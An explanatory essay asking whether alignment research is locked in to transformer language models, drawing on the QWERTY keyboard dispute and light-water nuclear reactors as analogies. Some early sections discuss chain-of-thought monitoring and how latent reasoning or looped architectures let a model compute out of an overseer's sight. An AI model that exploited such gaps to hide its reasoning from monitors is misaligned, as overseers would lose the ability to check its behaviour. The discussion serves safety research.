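# Whether alignment research risks lock-in to the current AI paradigm

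## What it would mean for alignment research to be locked in

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the "current emphasis tends to be on behaviour".

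Most alignment research now uses large language models, nearly all of which share one design, the transformer. This focus makes sense while the most powerful AI systems are language models. The worry is that powerful AI might come to be built differently, after researchers have spent years on methods that fit only one kind of system, and that switching could be slow and expensive. Economists use the term lock-in for this situation, in which a technology or research approach stays dominant because leaving it has become expensive, even if an alternative would be better.

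### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A program produces everything a chatbot writes by repeatedly picking one of these tokens, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the model again.

The model contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights or parameters. In a transformer, each layer turns the numbers that represent a token into new numbers. A mechanism called attention lets the layer draw on the parts of the input that matter most, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Each token passes through the same fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row the network can take before it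 outputs a token.

The weights start out random, and training sets them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a model with 32 billion parameters, which large companies rarely do. In pretraining, the network predicted the next token over about 5.5 trillion tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to improve its predictions. Together with two shorter stages, one on selected material and one on long documents, this took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 chips. Post-training took about nine more days. The team first trained the model on worked examples with long written solutions, then used preference training, which shifts the model towards the kind of output that human or AI judges rate as better. The final stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards success, for instance on mathematics problems and code that a program can check.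 Preference training, probably the best-known alignment method, therefore took up part of the last nine days out of about 56, and it worked on a network that pretraining had already shaped.

The product is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. People can read this chain. It also lets the model get around the cap on steps, because each token it writes becomes part of its input and the layers run again.

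*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) made this point precise. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through a step that people can read. In an ordinary transformer with 60 layers, that is about 60 layers' worth of work, and any longer line of reasoning has to go through the chain of thought. Reasoning that stays in the model's internal numbers is called latent reasoning. More room for latent reasoning will usually reduce monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what the overseer can observe, such as the chain of thought.

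### How large a change makes a new paradigm

People who disagree about whether "the current paradigm" will last may simply mean different things by it. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines it very broadly as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capability, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. In the narrower sense, it means transformer language models that reason in written text and that developers pretrain on large amounts of data, then train further on feedback and by reinforcement learning. The narrower sense is more useful for judging alignment methods because many of them depend on details that the broad definition leaves out. Prosaic alignment, which is research that assumes developers will build powerful AI with roughly today's methods, can also be broad or narrow depending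 on how much "roughly" allows.

Departures from the narrow recipe come in sizes:

1. A modified transformer. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same layers several times before it writes the next token (another name for this is recurrent depth). A diffusion language model usually keeps transformer layers as well, but it writes by repeatedly revising a whole block of text instead of adding one token at a time.
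2. A different network. A recurrent network carries a running summary from one token to the next, where a transformer looks back over the tokens themselves.
3. A different way of learning. A system might go on learning after release by updating a store of memories, or it might learn to pursue goals before it had any broad knowledge of the world.
4. No neural network at all, as in a symbolic program that works by explicit rules.

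On Google DeepMind's definition, the first two changes stay inside the paradigm, and much of the third probably does too. Its examples of a break from the paradigm are emulations of human brains and systems that make minimal use of learning. Someone can therefore expect the paradigm in this broad sense to continue and the transformer to disappear. The boundaries are also vague. Engineers can gradually replace a transformer's layers with new kinds, and there may be no clear point at which it stops being a transformer.

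### Three claims inside one worry

The worry about lock-in contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One is that research effort is stuck on the current paradigm. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Among the safety papers, the share on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an ideal agent is, however it happens to work inside) fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, as the field moved to language models. This looks like a collapse. But the 2020 sample had only about 35 safety papers, against roughly 1,300 in 2025, so the shares come to something like six papers then and eight now. The theorists do not seem to have left. A crowd arrived and went to work on something else. (Conference papers are also an imperfect guide to a community that, as Silva and Oduro themselves note, grew up mainly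 outside universities.)

Alignment researchers have good reasons to concentrate on language models. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which examines how alignment work might affect the misuse of AI, gives several: language models are the most generally capable systems available, developers are building AI agents around them, and similar models might one day direct robots. To show that alignment research is locked in, one would have to show that it keeps this focus after the reasons no longer apply.

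Another claim is that little alignment research would transfer, meaning that few of the methods, results or skills developed on one kind of AI system would still work on another. Kind (2025), in *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?*, points out that monitoring a chain of thought achieves nothing if the new system does not use natural language, and that today's tools for looking inside transformers might not apply to other networks. If symbolic AI succeeded after all, researchers might be "back at square one". Google DeepMind similarly concedes that many of the proposals in its plan would no longer be appropriate after a real paradigm shift. Kind's partial answer is that today's models can help with alignment research. A method that never transfers could still be useful if it produced a trustworthy assistant for studying whatever comes next.

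The remaining claim is that alignment work itself entrenches the paradigm. A company that comes to rely on reading chains of thought to catch misbehaviour has a reason to turn down a new architecture with more latent reasoning, even one that performs better. This may already have happened on a small scale. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI researchers, the company had limited its use of looping in its Astra model. Such entrenchment could be deliberate and wise. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish how they plan to trade performance against monitorability, and a company that took the request seriously might well decide to give up some performance.

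Some of the three claims can be true without the others. Effort could concentrate on transformers even if the methods transfer easily to other systems. Or the methods could fail to transfer, but the field could change direction quickly enough to drop them within a year.

### A test for lock-in

Most alignment researchers can work on one paradigm without the field being locked in to it. Suppose that ninety out of a hundred study transformers because transformers are the systems most likely to be dangerous. Then a more dangerous kind of system appears, and eighty of the ninety switch to studying it within a year. That field was not locked in to transformers, because nothing kept its researchers from moving when the danger did.

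Lock-in needs three conditions to hold together:

(i) Increasing returns: the option becomes more attractive the more people have adopted it.

(ii) A switching cost: moving to an alternative means spending money, relearning skills or giving something up.

(iii) A better alternative: some other option would have been better, and people could have chosen it.

Increasing returns can produce path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a well-known model of how this happens. Path dependence alone is not enough for lock-in, because the accidents might have favoured the best option.

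For AI development as a whole, Google DeepMind's plan offers good evidence on the first two conditions, although it does so to argue that the paradigm will continue. It describes a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital. The paradigm's success created demand for particular skills, companies and universities trained people in them, and those people are now best placed to improve the same paradigm. This is a case of increasing returns. There is also a switching cost, because moving to another paradigm would risk stranding the infrastructure and the workforce. But the plan notes that if the cost of training frontier models keeps growing exponentially, so does the reward for finding a cheaper approach.

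Alignment researchers are in a similar position, but they own few data centres. Their increasing returns come from shared models to experiment on, common software, earlier results to compare with, and colleagues who can follow the work. How hard it is for them to switch to another paradigm depends largely on how many of their methods would still work there. If most would, switching is easy and condition (ii) is only weakly met, however many people work on transformers today.

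Condition (iii) is the hardest to establish. Google DeepMind's plan finds little evidence of mature alternatives with comparable promise. For alignment, an alternative would also have to be better for safety, not just different. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the world got lucky because language models learn to speak, and absorb human knowledge and values, long before they are capable enough to take over, so people can talk to them and ask for their help while aligning them. If that is right, staying with the current paradigm loses nothing, and some entrenchment might even be welcome. But the argument relies on what models say being a fair guide to what they will do, and alignment researchers have not settled whether it is.

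The words "could have chosen" also matter, because the condition requires an option that people at the time had the means, and some reason, to take. An option that looks better only in hindsight does not qualify. When the charge is that alignment work entrenches the paradigm, the missed option is another design for AI. When the charge is that effort is stuck, the missed option can be more modest, such as dividing the same research budget differently to allow a larger hedge, meaning effort spent on possibilities other than the most likely one.

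### What each method takes for granted

How much would survive a change of paradigm depends on what each method assumes about the system in front of it.

Some methods assume only that the AI is a program. In sandboxing, for example, the operator runs the system in a confined environment with limited permissions to contain its mistakes. This works in much the same way on a transformer, a recurrent network or a set of hand-written rules.

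Preference training assumes more, because it needs a system that learns, though not necessarily a transformer. Google DeepMind's plan justifies amplified oversight (using AI to help people judge an AI's actions) on the same premise, that future systems will depend on learning and search and will therefore need an accurate signal of which actions are good. A system of fixed rules would not need that signal.

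The safety argument that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalise assumes a standard transformer, in which long reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought because the number of layers is fixed. If the 60 layers of the earlier example are run four times over, the model can take about 240 unseen steps between one token and the next. This weakens the assurance that its reasoning will appear in writing. Opaque serial depth can still be measured in such a model, and Redwood Research wants companies to report it for that reason.

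Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads an AI's chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour, assumes that the AI reasons in text. This assumption is independent of the others. A monitor could still read the reasoning of a recurrent network that wrote it out, but it might have very little to read from a transformer that relied heavily on latent reasoning.

Even if a method runs on a new system, its results can be misleading. For example, a questionnaire that reliably identifies language models that flatter their users will run on any system that can answer questions. But whether it still predicts flattery in a system that learns differently is unknown until someone compares that system's score with how it treats its users. Sandboxing avoids most of this problem because it does not depend on understanding the system, but for the same reason it reveals almost nothing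 about the system's goals.

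## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over whether lock-in happens

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in. Economists have argued about it since 1985, and in doing so have worked out much of what someone claiming lock-in has to prove.

### How QWERTY won, on David's account

The economic historian Paul David told the story of the keyboard's layout in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters to the paper, jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The firearms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

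QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam, and a few came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was worth little to an office without typists who had memorised its layout, a dependence David calls technical interrelatedness. It led to economies of scale, because as more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists had a reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave more offices a reason to buy them. The investment in training was also hard to reverse. Retraining a typist cost more than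 changing a machine's layout, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

David also concluded that the industry had settled prematurely "on the wrong system". The right one, in his view, was the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. TIME reported Dvorak's claim that it put 70% of keystrokes on the home row, compared with 32% on QWERTY. David wrote that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining a group of typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. He suggested that ordinary employers did not do the same because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

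### Arthur's model

The theory came from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He needed six years and fourteen rewrites to get the paper into a journal, according to IIASA, the research institute that issued the first version.

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time. Each arrives when an old machine wears out, so nobody can wait, and each picks whatever pays best at that moment and keeps it. The more people have already adopted a technology, the better it has become. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, makes half the adopters R-types, who lean towards A, and half S-types, who lean towards B:

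| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a₁ + r·m | b₁ + r·n |
| S-type | a₂ + s·m | b₂ + s·n |

The letters m and n stand for how many have already adopted A and B, and r and s stand for how much each earlier adoption is worth to R-types and S-types. R-types start out preferring A, so a₁ is larger than b₁. S-types start out preferring B, so b₂ is larger than a₂.

At first R-types choose A and S-types choose B, so A's lead, m − n, rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if by a coin toss. This is a random walk, and if r and s were zero it would go on forever, with the two market shares drifting towards half each. With increasing returns, the walk stops once A's lead exceeds (b₂ − a₂)/s, because A's popularity then outweighs an S-type's taste for B and S-types choose A as well. Everybody then chooses A, and its lead only grows. Likewise, R-types switch to B once B leads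 by more than (a₁ − b₁)/r. Mathematicians call these two limits absorbing barriers, because a walk that reaches one never comes back.

Suppose each earlier adoption of a technology adds one unit to its value for everybody, R-types initially value A 40 units above B, and S-types value B 20 units above A. Then A wins if it gets about 20 adopters ahead before B gets about 40 ahead. The standard formula for such random walks gives A a chance of 40/(40 + 20), or two in three. An observer who knew all the payoffs could calculate these odds and predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. A small subsidy might change which technology wins early on, but it would have no effect once either had reached its winning lead, because the gap in payoffs keeps widening.

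The result depends on returns continuing to rise. Arthur notes that the two technologies can share the market if both eventually stop improving with experience.

Nothing in this version makes the winner a bad choice. For that, Arthur used a numerical example with only one type of adopter, which Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reprint:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
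|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 34 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The second compares a little over 10 with 4 and does the same. After a hundred adoptions, the choice is between 20 and 4, because nobody has tried B. If everyone had chosen B from the start, its payoff would have matched A's after 30 adoptions, and the next adopter after a hundred would get 34. The early adopters of B would have lost out, though, and B's total payoff would have passed A's only after about 60 adoptions. Luck plays no part in this example, and A wins every time because each person considers only the next payoff.

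### The evidence for the better keyboard

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the keyboard example and the theory of lock-in. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. They retold the story for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason.

Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding the Navy's 1944 study, and eventually located a copy with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours and went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who had further training on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and gained 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the averages of the first four and last four. Learners improve from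 test to test, so averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting score and lowered its final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the starting scores alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Correcting only for that would still leave the Dvorak group ahead, but the report did not explain how the Navy had picked either group. Dvorak, who held the keyboard's patent, was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the study himself.

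Strong did his own study in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which was considering changing the US government's keyboards. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

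This is the better experiment, though a small one, and it answers a narrower question than people sometimes suppose. It compares switching with staying for people who already know QWERTY. For beginners choosing a layout, the evidence suggests only a small difference. Liebowitz and Margolis cite analyses of hand and finger movements that put it at a few percentage points. *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use* (Norman and Fisher, 1981), written outside the economists' dispute, is subtitled "Keyboard Layout Doesn't Much Matter". If that is right, David picked an example in which choosing the wrong layout would do little harm.

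### Three degrees of path dependence

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) made the more lasting contribution by distinguishing between three things that people call path dependence.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In second-degree path dependence, people may regret the choice because an alternative turns out to be better, but they could not have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, the error was remediable, meaning that people had a feasible way to recognise and reach a better outcome but failed to use it.

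The third degree corresponds to the condition that people "could have chosen" something better, and it is the only degree that is a failure somebody should have prevented. First- and second-degree cases are very common, and Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on lock-in use them to make the much bolder third-degree claim seem plausible.

They also doubt that third-degree cases are common in markets, because somebody could make money by correcting the error. In Arthur's numerical example, the first hundred payoffs from B add up to 1,885 and those from A to 1,495. A firm that owned B could outbid the owner of A by paying early adopters to choose B and recovering the money from later ones. Their favourite example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had a head start of about two years, but VHS cassettes held longer recordings, and VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within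 months of launching there.

Arthur had anticipated part of this objection. In his 1983 paper, he assumed that the competing technologies are open to all, and said explicitly that patentable techniques and trade secrets do not fit this assumption. The argument from ownership therefore limits where his model applies but does not show a mistake in it.

Liebowitz and Margolis's other remedy is foresight. They argue that if everyone's payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt the same technology, and a hundred adopters know the whole table, all hundred will choose B. They might, but all choosing A is also a stable outcome, because anyone who expects the other ninety-nine to choose A gets about 20 by choosing A too and only about 4 by choosing B alone. Arthur's 1989 article held that expectations about what later adopters will do can make lock-in worse, and the table alone doesn't determine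 whether those expectations will favor A or B.

### What the defenders replied

David answered his critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, arguing that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than they had presumed, and usually quite different. He also applied the idea to economics itself, attributing economists' resistance to historical explanation to the effort they had already put into other ways of thinking. This is a rare claim that a research field is locked in, but such claims are easy to make. Anyone whose idea meets resistance can say that the field has invested too much in the old one, when the field may have good objections. In *Paul David on Path Dependence*, Klein (2007), an economist on the critics' side, found a later restatement "surprisingly weak and tentative" on the disputed facts.

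Other defenders of lock-in rely less on the keyboard. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with qualifying the general belief that markets choose the best technology, so that it holds under some conditions and not under others. That point would stand even if every famous example failed. The Economic History Association's encyclopedia entry on *Path Dependence* points to railway gauges, the distance between the rails. New railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured another. This case clearly shows technical interrelatedness, whichever gauge was best.

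Some of the remaining disagreement is about what to compare. The online notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* call a situation inefficient if everybody would have been better off with the other technology but the gain no longer covers the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis would reply that switching costs are real costs, so staying put is now efficient. Both can be right, because the notes compare the present with what it would have been if people had adopted the other technology, while Liebowitz and Margolis compare the options people still have.

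### Experiments, and a fresh look at the typebars

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested the problem of expectations in a laboratory. Participants repeatedly chose between two platforms, paying a fee for access, and benefited from choosing the same platform as others. The experimenters decided which platform was inferior and made it the only one available for the first third of the market's life. In theory, such a market can settle on either platform. According to the summary quoted in the blog post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), participants in sixty markets "never got stuck on the inferior platform". This held whether the inferior platform charged the higher or the lower fee. A follow-up by Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), *Competing Matchmakers*, again found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality.

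The sixty-out-of-sixty result turned out to be fragile. Heggedal and Helland, in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012), replicated it and then raised the payoffs participants received when they failed to settle on one platform. The result disappeared, even though the better platform was still better and neither choice had become safer relative to the other. In later work, they found that efficiency did suffer when the inferior platform started with a monopoly.

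The experiment also leaves out much of Arthur's mechanism. Bozzo (2009) objected that its payoffs do not fit learning by doing, in which a technology improves because people use it, and that payoffs closer to Arthur's could easily produce lock-in. The better platform in the laboratory did not improve over time, whereas B in Arthur's example starts out worse and becomes good only after people have used it for a while. The experiments are evidence that people can abandon an established option for one that is visibly better, but they are much weaker evidence that people would switch to an option that still needs years of work.

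The economist Neil Kay then reopened the question of whether QWERTY was an accident in his 2013 paper, *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*. Typebars were most likely to jam when they were neighbours. With 26 letters among 44 typebars, some letters had to sit side by side, so the aim was to choose neighbours that rarely occur together in English. Kay counted how often letters on neighbouring typebars follow each other in *A Tale of Two Cities*. On an 1896 Remington with the QWERTY layout, this happens about once every 860 words. On the same machine, it would have happened every 27 words with the Dvorak layout and every 14 with an alphabetical one.

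So QWERTY was an excellent design for the machine it came with. The "hardware lottery" in AI research is a similar idea, that methods win partly because they suit the available chips. QWERTY's fit with its original machine weakens the claim that it won arbitrarily, but does not rule out lock-in, since the layout stayed after later machines removed the jamming problem. Arthur's 1983 paper describes this as the most common case in practice: people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. The worry that alignment research could become locked in to the current AI paradigm is most plausible in this form.

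### From typewriters to a research field

Whether QWERTY was a good choice depends on the date. In 1873 it was a good solution to jamming. In the 1890s many people had yet to learn to type and makers could change keyboards cheaply, so that was the time to adopt a layout better suited to touch typing, although Dvorak's evidence, which was weak, came decades later. By 1956 retraining experienced typists was not worth the cost.

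Someone who alleges lock-in therefore has to name the better alternative and a date at which people could have recognised and adopted it. The evidence should not come mainly from the alternative's inventor. It should also compare the alternative with what the same extra effort would have achieved on the old path, as Strong did with his second group of typists. This last test can be too harsh for a young research approach, because it compares the initial payoffs of 10 and 4 when the question is what happens after the thirtieth adoption. An advocate who makes that objection needs an independent reason to expect the young approach to improve faster.

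Several of Arthur's assumptions fit research only loosely. His adopters choose once and keep what they chose, while a researcher can change topics between projects or work on several at once. He assumes that returns keep rising, but a crowded research topic may offer less and less to each newcomer once the easier results are gone. Two approaches can coexist when returns diminish in this way. His adopters also care only about their own benefit, whereas an alignment researcher who cares whether the field succeeds has a reason to work on whatever others neglect, though hiring committees may not reward that work.

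His adopters also know how much they would gain from each technology today. Researchers often cannot know this about an approach nobody has tried. The economist Robin Cowan has modelled lock-in under this kind of ignorance. This ignorance makes a wrong choice more likely, but it also makes it harder to call the error remediable.

The lock-in assumption that best fits alignment research is that nobody owns the technologies, which Liebowitz and Margolis attacked. A company can own a model or a chip design, but nobody owns interpretability or the theory of ideal agents, so nobody can pay researchers to take up a neglected approach now and charge the field for its success later. Liebowitz and Margolis say their argument against lock-in is weaker outside markets, where no entrepreneur gets rich by supplying the better solution. The nearest equivalent in research is a funder, who can pay for early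 work on a neglected approach without having to earn the money back. But a funder does not go bankrupt by backing the dominant approach for too long, and so does not face the market pressure that rescued VHS.

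## Light-water nuclear reactors and safety rules written for one design

Liebowitz and Margolis's doubts about lock-in mainly concern private markets. Nuclear power was never purely a private market, because governments paid for and chose much of the technology. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran America's nuclear programme, accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the Second World War. Around 40% of the AEC's research money went to power reactors.

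In most reactors, a moderator slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, and a coolant carries away the heat to make steam. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. A gas-cooled reactor typically uses graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant. A heavy-water reactor uses water made with a heavier form of hydrogen, which absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water and lets the reactor run on natural uranium. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and after World War II the United States had large enrichment plants it had built for weapons.

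### From submarines to power stations

Light-water reactors make up about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear capacity. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traces this dominance largely to the US Navy, which developed the reactors heavily for submarines. The Navy needed a compact engine, and Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, tried two kinds of reactor. USS Nautilus, which first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, used pressurised water as its coolant. USS Seawolf used liquid sodium, which leaked, and the Navy later replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one.

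Compactness matters much less on land, but the AEC wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to show that the United States led the world in peaceful uses of the atom. Rickover's group had been designing a pressurised-water reactor for an aircraft carrier. The government cancelled the carrier project in 1953, and the AEC had the group build a power station instead. The station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in December 1957.

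Meanwhile, Britain and France were building gas-cooled reactors, and Canada was developing a heavy-water one. To win over European utilities, the United States signed an agreement in 1958 with Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The agreement offered loans for American-designed reactors and a guaranteed supply of enriched fuel.

At home, the manufacturers subsidized the reactors themselves. In 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price, so it would bear any overruns. General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on about a dozen of these "turnkey" contracts. But the prices persuaded utilities that nuclear power was cheap, and they ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967. The companies paying these subsidies already had the leading technology, and their lead grew, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis expected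 such subsidies to rescue neglected technologies.

### Whether a better reactor lost

According to Cowan, light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the market. This part of the history is well supported, but it is much harder to show that one of the other designs was better. Cowan is careful to say only that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies".

A helium-cooled reactor gives operators more time in an accident, because helium cannot boil away and the reactor's large mass of graphite heats up slowly. The helium also gets hotter than water does in a light-water reactor, so the plant can turn more of the heat into electricity. Heavy-water reactors can refuel without shutting down, and those in Canada had some of the best operating records in the world in the 1970s and 1980s.

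Some of this case came from people with a stake in it. Harold Agnew, who argued for gas-cooled reactors in Scientific American in 1981, was president of General Atomic, which sold them. Dvorak's evidence for his own keyboard had the same weakness.

The alternatives also had bad luck or bad engineering, and it is hard to tell which. Fort St. Vrain, a modest-sized gas-cooled plant in Colorado, had repeated water leaks and produced only about 15% of the electricity it could have during its ten years of commercial service. Britain began building the gas-cooled station Dungeness B in 1965, but it didn't supply electricity until 1983. A pressure tube burst at Canada's Pickering station in 1983, and the utility had to replace the tubes in four reactors years early. France had several gas-cooled reactors of its own, yet switched to American-designed light-water reactors in 1969 because the state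 utility expected them to be cheaper.

None of these comparisons is fair to the alternatives. By 1969 light water had received more than a decade of American funding and many orders, so France's decision is good evidence about costs in 1969 but poor evidence about what gas cooling could have become. Technology B in Arthur's numerical example would have looked just as weak at that stage.

Some writers are more confident that light water was the wrong choice. The commentary *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) holds that it blocked solutions that were "both safer and more economical". *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. They may be right, but designs that utilities built in small numbers have short safety records, and designs that were never built have none.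 The reactor case is good evidence of path dependence but much weaker evidence that the world chose the wrong technology.

### A careful planner can still choose badly

Cowan's *Tortoises and Hares* (1991) shows that such an outcome can arise without the Navy's special needs or Cold War politics. In his model, a central authority repeatedly chooses between two technologies of unknown merit, aiming for the greatest total benefit over the long run. Mathematicians call this a two-armed bandit problem, after a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. A player learns about a lever only by pulling it, and each pull of one lever is a missed chance to learn about the other.

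As a simplified example of how things go wrong, suppose a planner builds one plant per period, and each plant either succeeds or fails. The planner knows that light-water plants succeed half the time, while the gas-cooled design's success rate is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. The planner values each period's plant 10% less than the previous period's, because earlier benefits matter more.

On average the two designs look equally promising, but building a gas-cooled plant also provides information, so the planner should start with gas. Each success multiplies the odds that the gas-cooled design is good by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. The best policy is to give up on gas once failures outnumber successes by two. At that point the design has only about a 16% chance of being good, and further trials are not worthwhile.

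Suppose gas is the better design. The chance that failures will ever outnumber successes by two is (3/7)², or about 18%. If that happens, the planner builds light-water plants forever and never discovers the mistake. A more patient planner, who discounts each period by 5%, would wait until failures led by three and would abandon gas about 8% of the time.

In Cowan's model, the merits of both technologies are uncertain, and each improves with use, which makes the choice permanent. His doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, found that without such increasing returns, the authority never knows it has finished with a technology, because a run of bad results from one can send it back to the other. With increasing returns, it does reach a point where it knows this, and one technology eventually takes the whole market. Simulations suggested that stronger learning effects bring this point forward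 and make the inferior technology more likely to win.

The thesis also found that a planner does better on average than a free market, because the planner considers the future value of each choice. A planner who ends up with the worse technology has still made the best decisions the evidence allowed, so this is second-degree path dependence, in which the outcome is regrettable but could not have been remedied at the time.

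### Safety research for a water-cooled core

Once utilities were ordering dozens of light-water reactors, safety researchers concentrated on the accidents those reactors could have. The most important was the loss-of-coolant accident. Many light-water reactors keep their water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid at high temperature. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, because the water was also the moderator, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full power. Without cooling, this is enough to melt the fuel.

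An emergency core cooling system is supposed to prevent this by flooding the reactor with water. Around 1970, engineers in Idaho tested the idea on a small model and found that most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The AEC then held more than a hundred days of hearings, which led to detailed limits, such as a maximum calculated temperature of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal tubes around the fuel. Later in the decade, researchers in Idaho began deliberately causing loss-of-coolant accidents in a small working reactor.

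The temperature limit reflects how zirconium, the main metal in those tubes, reacts with steam and becomes brittle. The regulation therefore covers light-water reactors with uranium oxide pellets in zirconium-alloy tubes. The AEC's General Design Criteria of 1971, the basic list of what a US plant must have, were slightly broader, setting minimum requirements for water-cooled plants and offering guidance for other types.

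A helium-cooled reactor fits such rules badly. Its fuel can consist of tiny grains with ceramic coatings that withstand about 1,600°C, and it may not need a water-injection system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975, says that under the old rules, developers of other designs had to seek exemptions from requirements based on light-water reactors (NRC, 2026). They had to work out which rules did not apply, propose substitutes and persuade the regulator to accept them, while light-water developers could follow precedent. The law firm Orrick likewise writes in *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) that many newer designs "do not fit neatly" into the old framework.

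How much time and money the light-water rules added to licensing is uncertain. NEI Magazine reports that NRC officials expect the new framework to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying. These forecasts include savings from other changes, such as letting developers complete licensing in stages, so the light-water rules probably account for only part of the difference.

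Utilities placed their main wave of reactor orders in 1966 and 1967, several years before the General Design Criteria and the limits on emergency cooling. These safety rules therefore cannot have caused light water's early dominance, but they added to the cost of switching to another design later.

### What carried over to other designs

Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are by following chains of failures, was fairly easy to transfer between reactor designs. Analysts start with an event such as a broken pipe and work out what happens if each safety system in turn works or fails. They estimate a system's chance of failure from the ways its parts can fail. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000, this accident should happen about once in 10 million years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all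 the accident sequences to get an estimate for the plant.

Norman Rasmussen led the first large study of this kind, which covered two light-water plants and was published in 1975. Part of the method, tracing a failure back through its possible causes, came from missile engineering. In the late 1970s, General Atomic applied risk assessment to gas-cooled reactors.

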